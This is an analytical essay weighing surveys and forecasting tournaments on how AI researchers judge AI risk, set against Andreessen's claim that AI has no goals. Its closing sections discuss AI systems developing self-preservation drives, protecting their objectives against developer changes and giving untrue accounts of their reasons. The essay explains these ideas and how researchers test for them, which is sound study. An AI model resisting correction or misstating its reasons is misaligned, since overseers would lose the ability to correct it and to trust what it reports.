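In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers to describe in their own words the one thing that most worried them about AI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Existential risk came up in only 3.4% of the answers. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

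O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. They give their response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace compares the 4% with her own 15%, but that exaggerates the difference, because her figure includes people who answered a single question. The completion rates were about 5% for O'Donovan's survey and 14% for Grace's. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and acknowledge that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Anyone who rejects AI Impacts' results because of non-response can't consistently rely on O'Donovan's.

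Both results can be accurate, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and is nearly certain it will flood elections with fake videos, may well name the fake videos as her main worry. When AI Impacts' respondents rated specific harms in 2023, they also put fake videos above catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues' result can't contradict the 5% median because they deliberately avoided asking how likely a catastrophe is. They argue that asking for probabilities hides the diversity of opinion among researchers.

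The 3% also leaves out some related worries. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment, meaning whether AI systems act in line with human values. Alignment and control made up 4.0%, superintelligent or sentient AI 2.0%, and human disempowerment 1.0%. Some answers fell into several categories, so existential risk and these three together account for at most about 10%.

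The survey is evidence against the idea that the typical researcher is preoccupied with extinction. Most respondents also shared some of Andreessen's optimism, with 87% thinking that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. But few were as untroubled by the technology as he is. Only 1.4%, including one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software," said that nothing about AI worried them.

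## Are researchers' estimates good evidence about the risk?

A survey can accurately report what researchers believe even if the researchers are wrong. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed know how AI systems work, but Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. We can't check their extinction estimates against the outcome, but we can check whether their answers are consistent with each other and how their forecasts of nearer events have turned out.

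### Two dates for almost the same event

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would be feasible and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so HLMI, which could do every task, could also do every job. The date for full automation should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI, but it is 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

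Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the seven-decade gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the other question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility. It is hard to see how any of this could account for seven decades. Much of the gap is probably a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a change in wording that should not matter.

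An even smaller change to the question doubled the estimated time until HLMI. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by fixed years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

The extinction answers were steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% across four wordings. But the median was 5% whether or not the question set a limit of 100 years from 2023. That is odd, because the limit leaves 76 years for something to go wrong if HLMI arrives in 2047, and only seven if the relevant date is 2116. Many respondents were probably expressing a general sense of the danger rather than working it out from a timeline.

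### How the dated forecasts have held up

AI Impacts also asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, and about 250 people gave estimates for each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents expected the longest wait for AI that could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. They gave this a 50% chance of being feasible by 2050, 27 years after the survey.

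On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859 and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

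However, the survey required a solution "without more input from humans". Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). So on a strict reading, the Riemann proof doesn't count. A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 also leaves some probability for 2026. Still, people who expected to wait until 2050 for an unaided solution presumably didn't expect an assisted one within three years.

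A second forecast looks doubtful but has not been refuted. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance by 2045 of routinely and autonomously proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, including choosing what to prove. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more than good enough for those journals, but Riemann posed the problem, and a few famous results don't show that AI can do this routinely. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it managed either mathematical task. If the Riemann proof counts, that gap was wrong, because AI had not written a bestseller by 2006.

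The forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. Progress in mathematics is also weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for physical work, such as the estimate that it would be 17 years before a machine could install the wiring in a new house.

A poor forecast about mathematics is a reason to trust the respondents less, but it doesn't show whether their 5% is too high or too low. The five-category question assumes that HLMI arrives, so someone who is wrong about the date by twenty years could still be right about the consequences. Harm also depends on more than mathematical ability, including who uses the systems and whether people can correct them. Andreessen can fairly say that a program can prove theorems without wanting anything, and his opponents can reply that faster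 progress leaves less time to find and fix problems.

Forecasters do tie risk to speed. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked a panel of AI experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked about one world where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and another where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The medians come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

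| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 5%, since a disaster on this scale could leave most people alive. But optimists and pessimists on the panel both attributed the difference between the rows to rapid progress giving governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a large one. If AI is now moving faster than the 2023 respondents expected, this reasoning suggests more risk.

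### Do better forecasters agree?

The same institute had already compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They gave probabilities for a long list of events, explained their reasoning and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI, and that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

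Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for nuclear and biological experts, and 4.75% for general existential risk experts. The AI experts' median is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 10%. The tournament's question left out permanent disempowerment and anything after 2100, so lower answers than those to AI Impacts' broader question were to be expected. Still, the superforecasters, who have the proven record, gave a median about a thirteenth of 5%.

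It is unclear how much that record is worth here. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and superforecasters and experts had scored almost identically on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups had also expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world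 got, so they weren't just sceptical about technology in general.

The most accurate forecasters in the tournament did not cluster around one view of extinction, and the correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero. The tournament did support AI Impacts' use of medians, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But taking the median only cancels errors that differ from person to person, so if everyone underestimates AI, the median will be wrong in the same direction.

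Superforecasters and experts both disagree with Andreessen. Even a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Superforecasters are less worried than experts about extinction, but not about smaller disasters. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Most of the forecasters had in mind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI to want anything.

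### What happens when the answer is "1 in X"

A test that Karger's team ran on college graduates produced the most awkward result for anyone who quotes 5%. Some gave the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the ordinary way. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. The same reduction would turn AI Impacts' median of 5% into about 1 in 20 million, and 400 million expected deaths into about 400.

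The percentage format may inflate the estimates. People asked for a number from 0 to 100 tend to give whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, a very high probability for the extinction of a species. Asking for odds of "1 in X" isn't neutral either if respondents have just read about lightning, because the example strongly hints that X should be very large.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the effect explains her results. A person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would put 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers were sincere while people who answered around 5% really meant almost zero. Karger's result is, as far as she knows, the only one of its kind, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human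 machines gave similar or higher estimates, even though they had had more chances to see the odds of other rare events.

The rounding argument is good, but it covers only people who have a number in mind. If a respondent only feels that the danger is small but not negligible, the question's format could easily determine the figure they give. The argument about people who had thought more is weaker, because people who worry about AI also think about it more, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. AI researchers' training with numbers may protect them from the effect of format, but nobody has given them the lightning version of the question. Until someone does, the 5% figure is better evidence that researchers take the risk seriously than that the risk is 5% rather than 0.5%.

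### Have respondents considered the arguments?

An estimate is better evidence if the person making it has considered the reasons for and against it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how well AI experts know the ideas behind concern about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he reached through a fellowship he belonged to. The sample is small, and he acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to take part.

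Even so, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term means that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, and it is the core of the Russell argument that AI Impacts showed its respondents. Another 58% knew as little about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. For the alignment problem itself the share was 33%. (Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

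The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can turn off if it misbehaves, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, and advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first is very nearly Andreessen's position, and it isn't rare. Some 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", 35% that we can always turn them off, and 43% that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People in industry were the most inclined to see AI as a tool.

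But few of them drew Andreessen's conclusion. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 37% and 77% add up to 114%, at least 14% of respondents must have agreed both that AI will have no goals and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Similarly, 29% of those who knew instrumental convergence saw future AI as a mere tool, compared with 41% of those who didn't. But worry about AI could instead be what leads people to read the safety literature. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts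 for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. And when Field had respondents read a short passage about AI, in most cases a warning, they barely changed their minds.

Andreessen's side can use the survey too, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The survey also suggests that many of the people behind figures like the 5% have never examined the main argument for the danger. That makes the 5% figure less informative, but it weakens the answers of 0% just as much.

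### Guesses and the alternative to them

Some critics go further and object that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting AI's future. An engineer who estimates the chance that a bridge will fail has load tables and records of past failures. Nobody has anything similar for machines that surpass humans at everything.

Grace largely accepts this. She writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates and a prompt for more careful analysis. But she thinks they are useful in two ways. First, the surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if true. Second, governments have to guess anyway, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on how large its benefits and harms will be. She prefers the guesses of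 many well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

Her first point holds however bad researchers are at forecasting. Her second is weaker than it seems, because needing a guess doesn't make this one reliable, and Grace and colleagues themselves cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly. They recommend combining surveys with other noisy evidence, such as trends in AI progress, tests of current systems, economic models and the history of similar events. A government that followed this advice would not base its budget on the difference between 5% and 3%.

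The objection also counts against a confident estimate of zero. If nobody has the technical basis to say the risk is 5%, nobody has the basis to say it is 0%, and an investor has no better data than the researchers. A sceptic could reply that most imagined disasters never happen, so the estimate should start low and stay there until evidence raises it. That is reasonable, but it supports a low estimate rather than zero, and how low depends on what AI is compared with. Someone who compares it with electric lighting and the car, as Andreessen does, will start much lower than someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species.

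Andreessen's better defense is that he doesn't claim to have forecast anything. He rejects extinction risk as a category error, which doesn't require data. His claim that the risk is zero then depends entirely on the premise that AI has no goals.

### Is it true that AI has no goals?

Researchers treat that premise as a prediction about future systems, and it could turn out wrong. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, while 37% expected tools without goals. AI Impacts' respondents were more doubtful about machines that seek power, but they also disagreed with one another. Specialists would hardly be this divided if the premise were true by definition.

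The dispute is also partly about what "goal" means. If a goal requires a conscious wish, Andreessen may well be right that no existing system has one. But Russell's argument requires only that a system behave in ways that protect itself or its objective. Researchers can look for such behaviour by putting a model in a situation where its developers are about to change its objective and watching whether it acts differently.

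A model's account of its own reasons would be weaker evidence. A model trained on human writing could write about protecting its goals because people write such stories, and a model that does protect its goals might not mention it. In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Some 61% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and only 5% thought it very likely. If the majority is right, users probably won't be able to tell whether a model's statements about wanting to survive, or wanting nothing, are true.
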